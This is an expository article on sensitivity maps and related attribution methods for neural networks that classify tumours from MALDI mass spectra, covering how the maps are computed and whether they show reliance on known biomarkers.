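# Using sensitivity maps over raw spectra to check whether a medical classifier relies on known biomarkers

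## Spectra, biomarkers and what it means for a classifier to rely on one

Many laboratory instruments produce a spectrum from a sample of tissue or blood. The spectrum is a list of measured intensities whose peaks depend on the molecules in the sample. Researchers have trained neural networks to recognise disease directly from spectra, without first choosing which peaks the network should use. A sensitivity map plots, along the same axis as the spectrum, how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in each intensity. In medicine, the map is mainly used to check whether the network responds to biomarkers (measurable molecules whose level indicates a disease or a tumour type) or to an artefact of the measurement. Researchers disagree about how far the map can settle this, partly because of the chemistry of spectra and partly because "rely" has more than one meaning.

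### How tissue becomes a spectrum

A mass spectrometer gives molecules an electric charge and sorts the resulting ions by their mass-to-charge ratio, m/z. The horizontal axis of a mass spectrum shows this ratio, and the height at each value reflects how many ions with that ratio reached the detector. A molecule of mass m that picks up z protons, each of mass H, appears at (m + zH)/z. In MALDI, the technique behind most of the tumour studies, z is mostly one or two, according to *Review of Peak Detection Algorithms in Liquid-Chromatography-Mass Spectrometry*. With a single charge, the peak sits about one dalton (roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom) above the mass of the molecule.

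MALDI stands for matrix-assisted laser desorption/ionisation. The matrix is a coating of small molecules that absorb laser light and help lift larger molecules off the tissue as ions. In MALDI imaging, the instrument fires a laser at a grid of spots on a thin slice of tissue and records a full spectrum at each one. In *Deep Learning for Tumor Classification in Imaging Mass Spectrometry*, Behrmann, Etmann and colleagues (2017) placed their spots 150 micrometres apart, fired 1,600 laser shots at each and covered m/z values from 500 to 4500. Each of their spectra is a list of about 27,000 intensities.

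Hospitals store tumour samples in paraffin wax after fixing them in formalin and removing the water. Formalin ties proteins to one another, and according to *Advances in MALDI Mass Spectrometry Imaging Single Cell and Tissues*, this cross-linking long made the samples look unusable for protein analysis. Two treatments made the analysis possible. Antigen retrieval uses heat to loosen the cross-links, and digestion with the enzyme trypsin cuts the proteins into short chains, or peptides, on the slice. Kriegsmann, Zgorzelski and colleagues (2020), in *Mass Spectrometry Imaging for Reliable and Fast Classification*, cut slices three micrometres thick, dissolved the wax, heated the slices in water at 95 °C for half an hour, sprayed on trypsin, waited two hours at 50 °C and then sprayed on the matrix. Casadonte, Friemel and colleagues (2026), in *MALDI-MSI Profiling of Effusion Cytology Cell Blocks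 Distinguishes High-Grade Serous Ovarian Carcinoma*, follow nearly the same steps.

To measure tissue from many patients at once, researchers take a small cylinder of tumour from each patient's sample and set the cylinders side by side in a new block, called a tissue microarray. The instrument then measures a slice of that block in a single run. Tissue from different microarrays usually goes through different runs, which matters for what a classifier can learn.

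A peptide appears as a series of peaks because its copies differ in how many carbon-13 atoms they contain. Carbon-13 is one dalton heavier than ordinary carbon and makes up about 1.1% of carbon atoms. A peptide of 1,400 daltons has some sixty carbon atoms, so many copies contain one carbon-13 atom and some contain two or more. The peaks are one m/z unit apart (half a unit if the ions carry two charges), and with sixty carbons the second is roughly two-thirds as high as the first. One peptide's isotope peaks are close together, but the different peptides of one protein can appear anywhere on the m/z axis. Kriegsmann and colleagues attribute three peaks, at m/z 810.4, 865.4 and 1410.7, to the protein cytokeratin 5. A classifier that responds to cytokeratin 5 could be using any of them.

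Some peaks don't come from peptides. *6-Aza-2-Thiothymine as an Alternative Matrix for Spatial Proteomics with MALDI-MSI* reports that the most popular matrix for this work forms clusters that produce their own peaks between m/z 700 and 1200. A mass alone doesn't identify a peptide either, because different peptides can have almost the same mass. MS/MS identification, in which the instrument breaks up the ions of one peak and measures the fragments, provides better evidence. But most imaging runs record no fragments, as Li, Meyer and colleagues (2025) note in *Spatial Proteomics by Parallel Accumulation‐Serial Fragmentation Supported MALDI MS/MS Imaging*. Researchers then often match the masses against peptides from a separate measurement, and typically find several candidates for one peak. For example, the peak at m/z 1406.7 in Kriegsmann and colleagues' lung tumour data has two candidates,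 cytokeratin 7 and cytokeratin 6A.

A Raman spectrum is produced by scattered light. The instrument shines light of a single wavelength on the sample. Most of the light scatters unchanged, but a small fraction exchanges energy with the vibrations of the molecules and scatters at a shifted frequency. The spectrum's axis gives the size of that shift as a wavenumber. Oancea, Seciu-Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Biomedical Raman Spectroscopy*, describe tissue spectra as superpositions of signals from proteins, lipids, nucleic acids and carbohydrates, on top of a fluorescence background that can hide the weaker peaks. Because many different molecules share the same kinds of vibration, a Raman band usually indicates a class of molecule, whereas a well-identified peak in a mass spectrum can indicate a single protein.

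### Known markers and missing peak lists

Pathologists already use protein markers to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Treatment depends on the type, but the look of the cells under the microscope does not always identify it. When it doesn't, the pathologist stains slices of the tumour with antibodies, each of which binds to a particular protein and makes it visible as colour. Kriegsmann and colleagues report such stains for 939 lung tumours, 499 adenocarcinomas and 440 squamous cell carcinomas. An antibody against cytokeratins 5 and 6 stained 94% of the squamous tumours and 2% of the adenocarcinomas. Staining for cytokeratin 7 was positive in 97% of the adenocarcinomas but also in 21% of the squamous tumours, and because of this low specificity it is not recommended for telling the two apart. The usual markers are cytokeratin 5/6 and p40 for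 squamous tumours, and Napsin-A and TTF-1 for adenocarcinomas.

Balanced accuracy puts the performance of such a test into one number. It is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes:

balanced accuracy = ½ (TP/P + TN/N)

P is the number of cases in one class, and TP is the number of those the test classifies correctly; N and TN are the same counts for the other class. A test that calls every tumour squamous scores 50%, regardless of how many cases are in each class. Cytokeratin 5/6 alone reaches about 96% and cytokeratin 7 about 88%, based on the staining figures above.

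Other cancers have less reliable markers to check a classifier against. For tumours of the ampulla, where the bile duct meets the gut, pathologists weigh cytokeratin 7, cytokeratin 20, CDX2 and MUC1 against each other. Jensen, Lellmann and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting MALDI imaging data for rare types of ampullary cancer*, describe the results as repeatedly ambiguous, with "mixed type" as the label of last resort. Even a good marker can produce a peak that is only moderately informative. When Kriegsmann and colleagues trained a classifier on only the cytokeratin 5 peak at m/z 1410.7, its balanced accuracy was 67.5%, far below that of the antibody stain. A classifier that works well on spectra must be combining that peak with others.

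Traditional classifiers make it easy to see which peaks they rely on. Peak picking first reduces the spectrum to a list of positions and heights. Kriegsmann and colleagues began with 263 peaks, discarded the faint ones and gave the remaining 195 to a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They then ranked the peaks by their contribution and selected the top eight for MS/MS identification. Casadonte and colleagues narrowed 482 peaks to 21. Both studies produced a short list of masses that anyone can compare with the known markers.

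A network trained on the whole spectrum does not come with such a list. The networks of Behrmann and colleagues take in all of the about 27,000 intensities, and Jensen and colleagues also skip peak picking. In the network that Behrmann and colleagues designed for mass spectra, the early layers combine neighbouring intensities, later layers combine those combinations, and the last layer draws on the entire axis. Every intensity can therefore reach the output, so listing the network's inputs does not show which ones it relies on. Its 13,935 trained parameters do not correspond to individual peaks either. Researchers have to reconstruct a list from the trained network's behaviour. One way is to use a sensitivity map, which plots the derivative of the output with respect to each intensity.

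### Three claims about a peak

If the reconstruction ranks the cytokeratin 5 peak highest, the result can be read in three ways. The first is that the network relies on the peak, meaning that its output changes if the peak changes while the rest of the spectrum stays fixed. This is a claim about one trained network, and testing it doesn't require the true diagnoses. The second is that the network's accuracy falls when the peak is removed. The third is that the peak is associated with the disease, meaning that its level differs between the two kinds of tumour. This is a claim about patients, and whether it is true doesn't depend on any network.

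Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, imagine a doctor with a panel of biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, and whether a given one is necessary for the best possible prediction or could be replaced by others. These are different statistical relations, and Ewald and colleagues say that no importance score can give insight into more than one of them at a time.

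"Removed" is ambiguous as well. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, set out two common procedures. Write L for the loss (a penalty for wrong predictions), Y for the true class, f for the trained model, X for all the inputs, X₋ⱼ for all of them except input j, and E for the average over cases. The analyst can keep the model and shuffle the values of input j among the cases, which gives a scrambled input X̃ⱼ, or can train a new model f₋ⱼ that never receives input j:

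shuffling: E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

retraining: E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Shuffling an input measures how much this particular model's accuracy depends on it, while retraining without it tests whether the other inputs can make up for its absence.

An invented example shows how much the claims can differ. Two tumour types, squamous and adenocarcinoma, are equally common, and each spectrum has only three peaks. Peaks A and C come from two peptides of the same marker protein, and peak B comes from a matrix cluster. Uneven coating shifts the heights of all three peaks at a spot by the same amount d, which is −2, 0 or +2 with equal probability for both tumour types. A and C both have height 11 + d in squamous tumours and 9 + d in adenocarcinomas, while B has height 10 + d in both. Training happens to produce a classifier that computes A − B and outputs "squamous" when the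 result is positive. The shift cancels, so the result is +1 for every squamous tumour and −1 for every adenocarcinoma, and the balanced accuracy is 100%.

| Peak | Output changes when the peak changes | Balanced accuracy after shuffling the peak | Balanced accuracy after retraining without it | Associated with tumour type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (marker protein) | yes | 50% | 100% | yes |
| B (matrix cluster) | yes | 67% | 67% | no |
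| C (marker protein) | no | 100% | 100% | yes |

Peak B has the heights 8, 10 and 12 equally often in both tumour types, so on its own it carries no information about the tumour. The classifier still relies on B because subtracting it cancels the shift in A. With A alone, the best possible rule is right two times in three, because the heights of A overlap between the types (9, 11 and 13 against 7, 9 and 11). Statisticians call an input like B a suppressor variable. The construction, with signal plus noise in one input, the same noise alone in another, and weights of 1 and −1, follows *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). B comes from the matrix, so a researcher who saw it at the top of a list and took it for a new biomarker would be mistaken.

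Peak A is a marker that the classifier uses, yet the retraining test assigns it no importance because a new classifier can compute C − B instead. Peak C is as good a marker as A, but this classifier doesn't use it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes the general case, in which two strongly dependent features may each be important individually but get very low scores from a method that conditions on the other.

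A model can rely on an input that doesn't help it predict the target. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that computes x₁ − x₂, where both inputs are the same noise, unrelated to the target. The inputs cancel, so the model always predicts zero, but shuffling x₁ raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3.

This kind of redundancy seems to be common in real spectra. Kriegsmann and colleagues retrained their random forest on shorter and shorter lists of peaks. Accuracy was 90.6% with all 195 peaks and also with the top eight, so the forest could do without the other 187, whether or not they were associated with the tumour type. They reported that accuracy began to decline with fewer than six peaks, but the 88.7% they got with three is still inside the confidence interval for six. Accuracy fell steeply, to 72.6%, when they went from three peaks to two by removing m/z 1406.7, the possible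 cytokeratin 7 peak. The two remaining peaks were both from cytokeratin 5, and removing one of them lowered accuracy by only another five points.

Saying that a network relies on a known biomarker means both that the network relies on a peak and that the peak is associated with the disease. Antibody staining of many tumours, together with MS/MS identification of the peak, can support the association independently of the network. Reliance has to be shown by tests on the network. An association found only in the network's own training data is much weaker evidence of a link to the disease. If all the squamous tumours sat on one microarray and all the adenocarcinomas on another, any peak that one measurement run happened to raise would be associated with tumour type in those data. The measurement run would then be a confounder, something other than the disease that differs between the classes,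 and a network could reach a high balanced accuracy by using it.

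## How a sensitivity map is computed from a spectrum

A sensitivity map is computed in much the same way as a neural network is trained. During training, a computer calculates how the network's error would change with each of its weights. To make a map, it keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the output would change with each intensity in the spectrum. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using such derivatives of the output to explain single predictions. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied them to deep networks for images and introduced the name "saliency map". Behrmann and colleagues applied the method to mass spectra, and also rescaled each value and averaged the maps of many spectra.

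### Forward to a score, back to the intensities

A digitised mass spectrum divides the m/z axis into narrow intervals, or bins, and xₖ is the intensity in bin k. In the forward pass, each unit of the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the result. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which sets negative values to zero. The last layer produces one score per class, called the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The researcher then picks one logit or probability as the output f to differentiate.

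The backward pass applies the chain rule from f towards the input, one layer at a time. At a ReLU with a positive sum the derivative passes through unchanged, and at a ReLU with a negative sum it becomes zero. For example, take a spectrum with only two intensities and a network with two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), f = h₁ − 4h₂

With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the forward pass gives h₁ = 5, h₂ = 0 and f = 5. In the backward pass, f changes by 1 per unit of h₁, and h₁ changes by 2 per unit of x₁ and by −1 per unit of x₂. The second hidden unit is inactive and contributes nothing, so the map is (2, −1). If the intensities are swapped (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3), only the second hidden unit is active and the map becomes (4, −4). A map therefore describes the network's behaviour only near the spectrum it was computed from.

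A single backward pass yields the derivatives for all bins at once. Raising the intensities one at a time and rerunning the network would take an extra forward pass for every bin, or 27,268 for each spectrum of Behrmann and colleagues. The derivatives also form a linear approximation of the network near x:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σₖ δₖ ∂f/∂xₖ

This holds for small changes δ. It doesn't say what would happen if a whole peak disappeared.

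A positive value means that a slightly higher intensity in that bin would raise the output. When Behrmann and colleagues mapped the probability of adenocarcinoma against squamous cell carcinoma, a negative value meant that a higher intensity would favour squamous cell carcinoma. Simonyan and colleagues discarded the sign and ranked pixels by absolute value. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs, where an object can be lighter or darker than its background. They found the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Spectra are more like the digits because a peak always adds intensity, so taking absolute values would remove the information about which tumour type a peak favours.

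### Logit or probability

With two classes, the probability of class 1 depends only on the difference between the logits, s = z₁ − z₂:

p = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

Differentiating with respect to s gives dp/ds = e^−s / (1 + e^−s)², which equals p(1 − p). The chain rule then gives the derivative for each bin:

∂p/∂xₖ = p(1 − p) (∂z₁/∂xₖ − ∂z₂/∂xₖ)

For a single spectrum, the factor p(1 − p) is the same in every bin, so the gradients of the probability and the logit difference rank the bins identically. The choice between them matters only when a researcher compares or averages maps of different spectra. The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so if the logit gradients are equally large, a spectrum at p = 0.5 contributes about 25 times as much to an average of probability gradients as one at p = 0.99. If the network gives 90 such spectra a probability of 0.99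 and 10 a probability of 0.5, those 10 supply about 74% of the average.

Etmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Relevance Regularization*, derive this relation and generally advise using logits, because maps of the probability shrink towards zero as a prediction becomes certain. They describe the earlier map of Behrmann and colleagues as a logit gradient, but Behrmann and colleagues define it on the predicted probability, after softmax. The difference could be large, because Behrmann and colleagues averaged over training spectra, and their network classified these with a balanced accuracy of about 95% on the lung tumour task. Most of the predicted probabilities were therefore probably far from 0.5, in which case a minority of borderline spectra dominates the published map. The choice matters much less for a network like Jensen and colleagues', whose predictions tend to stay close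 to 0.5, because the factor is still 0.21 at p = 0.7.

Probability gradients are useful when a researcher wants a map specifically of borderline spectra, where a small change in a peak could change the diagnosis. But to find out which peaks a network relies on across all patients, it makes more sense to give every spectrum the same weight.

The gradient of one class's logit can also mislead. Suppose z₁ = 3a + b and z₂ = 3a − b, where a and b are two intensities. The gradient of z₁ is three times as large for a as for b, yet a has no effect on the diagnosis because it cancels in the difference z₁ − z₂ = 2b. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit of one class because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. This is a weak reason in a two-way diagnosis, where evidence against one tumour type is evidence for the other. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and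 colleagues, 2016) suggests subtracting the mean over all classes from the last layer's weights. With two classes, the result is half the logit difference. Because anything added equally to both logits cancels, the gradient of a single logit can be altered without changing any prediction.

### Scaling and averaging

The raw derivative is a change in output per unit of intensity, and a unit does not mean the same thing in every bin. As Etmann and colleagues explain, a fixed number of extra ions can be a very large relative change for a rare ion and a minuscule one for an abundant ion. Behrmann and colleagues therefore multiplied each derivative by σₖ, the standard deviation of the intensity in bin k over the training set:

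sensₖ(x) = σₖ ∂f/∂xₖ

The product of the derivative for bin k and σₖ, the bin's standard deviation in the training data, estimates how far the output moves when the bin's intensity changes by a typical amount. This product doesn't depend on the units of intensity. If the units are a hundred times larger, σₖ falls to a hundredth and the derivative rises a hundredfold. But σₖ includes every source of variation in the training data, so a bin that varies because of uneven matrix coating or differences between measurement runs gets as large a multiplier as one that varies just as much because of the tumour.

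Behrmann and colleagues then averaged the scaled values over the training spectra to describe the network's general behaviour, not only its response to one spectrum. The average can hide a bin that matters. Baehrens and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from *Iris setosa*, which has smaller petals, and *Iris virginica*, which has larger ones. A larger petal makes a *setosa* flower more like *versicolor* and a *virginica* flower less like it, so averaging over both species can cancel the two effects. Something similar would happen with a peptide whose level is intermediate in one tumour type and either high or low in the other. If the scaled value is +0.4 for half the spectra and −0.4 for the rest, the mean is zero even though the network responds to the peak in every spectrum.

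Averaging absolute values gives 0.4 in this case, but it loses the direction and stops random fluctuations from cancelling. Etmann and colleagues averaged separately over the spectra of each class, using the logit of the correct class each time. This prevents cancellation between classes but not within a class. Jensen and colleagues averaged within each tissue sample and divided the mean by the standard deviation of the scores in that sample. This favours bins with steady scores, so a mean of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05 ranks above a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by this standard deviation differs from multiplying by σₖ, which measures how much the intensities vary, not the scores.

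### Multiplying by the intensity

Another group of methods multiplies the derivative by the intensity itself. The simplest is gradient times input:

Rₖ = xₖ ∂f/∂xₖ

Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product of the gradient and the intensity as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the intensity were set to zero. A bin with zero intensity therefore always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that, if black is coded as 0, such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Similarly, a peak missing from a spectrum cannot appear in the map, even if the network based its diagnosis on that absence. The raw gradient can still be large there.

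Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) looks quite different. It starts with the value of the output and shares it out backward, giving each unit a portion according to how much it contributed to the sum in the next layer. Under the z-rule, unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (hᵢwᵢⱼ / aⱼ) Rⱼ

where hᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is its weight in unit j of the next layer, and aⱼ is the total that unit j computes before its ReLU, including the bias. In the two-intensity network with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the whole output of 5 goes to h₁. The sum in h₁ is 6 − 1, so x₁ receives 6 and x₂ receives −1. Gradient times input gives the same numbers, 3 × 2 and 1 × (−1).

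LRP and gradient × input agree in every network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, as Shrikumar and colleagues show. Suppose the LRP scores in one layer already equal Rⱼ = hⱼ ∂f/∂hⱼ. This is true at the output, where the score is f and the derivative is 1. If unit j is active, hⱼ equals aⱼ and cancels the denominator, so the unit passes hᵢwᵢⱼ ∂f/∂hⱼ back to unit i. If unit j is inactive, both methods pass back zero. Summing over j gives hᵢ ∂f/∂hᵢ, so the methods also agree in the preceding layer, and by repetition at the spectrum. Etmann and colleagues use this result to compute LRP for mass spectra with an ordinary backward pass.

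Many LRP programs add a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that gradient times input has no denominator, so it doesn't need this correction, which can itself distort the scores. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used a fairly large ε of 0.1 and got smoother maps that still resembled gradient times input. So if LRP under these rules and gradient times input highlight the same peak in a ReLU network, one result does not independently confirm the other.

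### One classifier, three rankings

The choice of method can reverse a ranking of bins, even for a linear classifier. One example is the score f = x₁ + 0.05x₂ + 2x₃, computed from three bins. Its gradient is the same for every spectrum, so averaging doesn't change the first two measures below. Gradient times input is calculated at the mean intensities.

| Bin | Weight | Mean intensity | Standard deviation | Raw gradient | Scaled gradient | Gradient times input |
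|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 50 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 100 |

The raw gradient ranks the bins 3, 1, 2. This ranking is the right one for a researcher who wants to know which bin would move the score most if its intensity rose by one unit, but the ranking depends on the units. If bin 2 is recorded in units a hundred times larger, its weight becomes 5 and it moves from last place to first.

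The scaled gradient ranks the bins in the order 1, 2, 3, by how much the usual variation in each bin moves the score. If the bins vary independently, the variance of the score is 1² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 1.29, of which bin 1 accounts for 78% and bin 3 for 3%.

Gradient times input ranks the bins 3, 2, 1. It divides the score of an average spectrum, 107, into the amounts that the three intensities add compared with zero, and bin 3 adds 100. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same distinction with two investments. The next dollar would earn more in the one with the higher return, but the other can account for most of the final capital because much more money went into it. The paper calls a measure of the return local and a measure of the contribution to the final capital global.

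The scaled gradient is the most suitable of the three for checking what separates two tumour types. Bin 3 adds almost the same amount to every spectrum's score, so it hardly helps to tell one tumour from another.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A network can rely on a peak and still have a derivative of zero there. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then saturates and stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The same could happen at a marker peak if the network responds to the peak's presence but not to its exact height once it is tall enough.

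Softmax adds a second kind of saturation, because the probability flattens near 0 and 1. Using logits avoids this but doesn't fix saturation inside the network. Gradient times input doesn't fix it either, since a zero gradient gives zero at any intensity. In a ReLU network, LRP's z-rule gives the same zero as gradient times input, although Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP among the methods that address saturation. Averaging over spectra helps if the peak is small enough in some of them for the network to respond to its height.

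The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is integrated gradients. The researcher chooses a reference spectrum x′, called the baseline, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual spectrum:

IGₖ = (xₖ − x′ₖ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xₖ dα

In the example with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives the input a score of 1, which is the full change in output. In general, the scores of all bins add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral by a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. If the scores don't add up to f(x) − f(x′), the sum needs more steps. Jensen and colleagues used 1,000 steps for their tumour spectra.

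The baseline is harder to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for an input that conveys no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines it similarly. Jensen and colleagues used a spectrum of zeros. For a two-class tumour classifier, a neutral baseline should give a probability near 0.5, and a spectrum of zeros may not. Zero also may not mean "no ions", because Jensen and colleagues first standardised the spectra of each tissue area by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. After that step, zero seems to correspond to an average intensity.

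In the three-bin example, a baseline of zeros gives the same scores as gradient times input. If the baseline is the mean spectrum, a spectrum one standard deviation above the mean in every bin gets scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the same as the scaled gradients. Changing only the baseline moves bin 3 from first place to last.

Mathematical arguments for integrated gradients leave this choice open. Sundararajan and colleagues derived the straight line from a short list of axioms, such as that two inputs playing the same role get equal scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives other sets of axioms that do single out the method. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains a property that is useful for spectra.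 The scores stay the same when the units and zero point change, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, provided that the model and the baseline change accordingly. Gradient times input lacks this property because its reference is always zero.

### Smoother and coarser maps

Raw gradients often look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues followed the derivative for one pixel while changing an image too slightly for a person to notice, and it fluctuated strongly. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the resulting maps:

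SGₖ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∂f(x + εᵢ)/∂xₖ

Each εᵢ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest input values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses similar settings. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, so their comparison shows only that the maps look better, not that they describe the network more accurately.

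The recommended noise level may not suit spectra. If the tallest peak is 100 units high and a marker peak is 5, noise of 10% has a standard deviation of about 10 units and hides the marker peak. Scaling the noise to each bin's standard deviation would avoid this. Averaging the map over thousands of training spectra, as Behrmann and colleagues did, also smooths it, using real differences between spectra instead of artificial noise.

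Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for images, stops the backward pass before it reaches the input. It uses the last convolutional layer, in which small filters slide along the input and each produces a row of values called a feature map. Write Aᵐᵢ for the value of feature map m at position i, Z for the number of positions and z for the logit of the chosen class:

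αₘ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂z/∂Aᵐᵢ, Lᵢ = ReLU(Σₘ αₘAᵐᵢ)

The weight αₘ measures how strongly the logit responds to feature map m on average, and the ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The sensitivity map has as many positions as the convolutional layer, which was a 14 by 14 grid in the image networks of Selvaraju and colleagues.

The loss of detail is serious on spectra. IsotopeNet, the network that Behrmann and colleagues designed, moves its filters in steps of five and then three, which reduces 27,268 bins to 1,820 positions. Each position covers about 2.2 m/z units on average, so Grad-CAM could not separate isotope peaks one unit apart. IsotopeNet also has only one feature map at that point, and its values are never negative. Grad-CAM would multiply the whole map by a single weight, so the result would be a scaled copy of the map, or zero everywhere if the weight is negative. It could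 not show that one peak favours adenocarcinoma and another squamous cell carcinoma. Grad-CAM does not apply to the network of Jensen and colleagues, which has no convolutional layers.

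## The case that a map can show reliance on known markers

If a network ignores a bin, the derivative for that bin is zero in every spectrum, so its average over many spectra is also zero. A non-zero value in an averaged sensitivity map therefore means the output responds to that bin in at least some spectra. Because peaks in a mass spectrum have fixed positions, a researcher can look up which molecule probably produced the signal. If it is a known marker of one tumour type, and a higher intensity moves the output towards that type, the network is using real biology for at least part of its diagnosis. If the map has large values where no molecule could plausibly produce a signal, the network may be using an artefact.

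Behrmann and colleagues brought this check to mass spectrometry and applied it to two networks. The map of one network had peaks at known markers of lung cancer. The other network was more accurate, but its map contained a pattern that they judged biologically implausible.

For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, which Etmann and colleagues suggest comparing with known cancer biomarkers. A sensitivity map allows the same comparison for neural networks.

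### A network built around isotope patterns

IsotopeNet, the network behind both maps, is named after the series of isotope peaks that each peptide produces. Each unit in a convolutional layer depends on only a limited stretch of the spectrum, called its receptive field. Behrmann (2019) explains in *Principles of Neural Network Architecture Design* how the designers matched the receptive field to the width of an isotope pattern.

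They began with averagine, an imaginary amino acid with the average composition of those in human proteins. It gives an estimate of the number of carbon atoms, n, in a peptide of a given mass. If 1.1% of carbon atoms are carbon-13, the probability that a copy of the peptide contains k of them is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × 0.011ᵏ × 0.989ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With sixty carbon atoms, the probabilities for k = 0 to 4 are about 0.51, 0.34, 0.11, 0.02 and 0.004. Behrmann ignores isotopes with probabilities below 0.005, which leaves roughly four peaks for a peptide of this size. Heavier peptides have more peaks, but the bins also become wider at higher m/z, so the number of bins per pattern falls. A receptive field of 43 bins, about seven m/z units on average, is larger than the estimated pattern at every mass.

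The filters' step size follows from the same chemistry. An average bin is 0.163 daltons wide, so about six bins cover the distance between neighboring isotope peaks. Moving a filter six bins at a time would give roughly one position per peak. The designers chose five instead to lose less information where the bins are wide, then added a second step of three to reach the intended receptive field.

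A layer with separate weights at each position follows the convolutions, so the network can give one peptide a large weight and its neighbour none. The final layer then combines all positions along the axis.

This design does not force the network to detect isotope patterns. A filter covering 43 bins could equally respond to a sloping baseline or to a small sideways shift of the peaks. Behrmann warns against relying too much on the analogy with image networks, because experiments have found that those networks can depend heavily on texture instead of building up from edges to shapes to whole objects, as they are supposed to do.

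The design seems to suit the data. Behrmann and colleagues found that IsotopeNet was more accurate on both of their tasks than ResidualNet, a more conventional network with about 2.1 million trained parameters, roughly 150 times as many as IsotopeNet. But the two networks differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that the receptive field caused the higher accuracy.

### Two diagnostic tasks

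The data came from 12 MALDI imaging measurements of tumour microarrays. To distinguish adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma of the lung, Behrmann and colleagues used 4,672 spectra, all from regions that a pathologist had marked as relevant for the diagnosis. To distinguish lung tumours from pancreas tumours, they used 27,475 spectra from entire tissue cores, including some spots without tumour cells.

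These numbers are much larger than the number of patients. The cores were 0.6 to 1 millimetre across, so at a spacing of 150 micrometres even the largest had room for only about 35 spots.

As a baseline, Behrmann and colleagues used a rank test to check each m/z value separately for a difference between the classes. They used the 5 to 100 most discriminative values as input to linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that computes a weighted sum. The table shows balanced accuracies for single spectra and for whole cores, where each core is assigned the class predicted for most of its spectra. The baseline column gives the worst and best results across the different numbers of selected values, and the network columns give the median of four training runs.

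| Task | Selected m/z values | ResidualNet | IsotopeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung subtypes, single spectra | 75.8–78.7% | 82.4% | 84.5% |
| Lung subtypes, cores | 78.8–86.0% | 87.0% | 88.5% |
| Lung or pancreas, single spectra | 79.4–84.0% | 92.1% | 96.2% |
| Lung or pancreas, cores | 87.6–91.8% | 97.3% | 100.0% |

For lung subtypes, IsotopeNet's accuracy is 5.8 percentage points higher than the best baseline's on single spectra but only 2.5 points higher on cores, which is not much more than the variation between training runs. (In the accompanying text, the baseline's accuracy on cores is 82.7%, which is within the range in the table but below its maximum.) The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, because its best result comes from choosing the number of m/z values after seeing the accuracies.

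*Research progress of deep learning applications in mass spectrometry imaging data analysis*, a 2024 Chinese review, adds that an earlier method by Boskamp and colleagues was about as accurate as the network on the same lung data. That method used linear discriminant analysis on patterns extracted from the spectra. So the network's accuracy on lung subtypes was respectable but was not the study's main interest.

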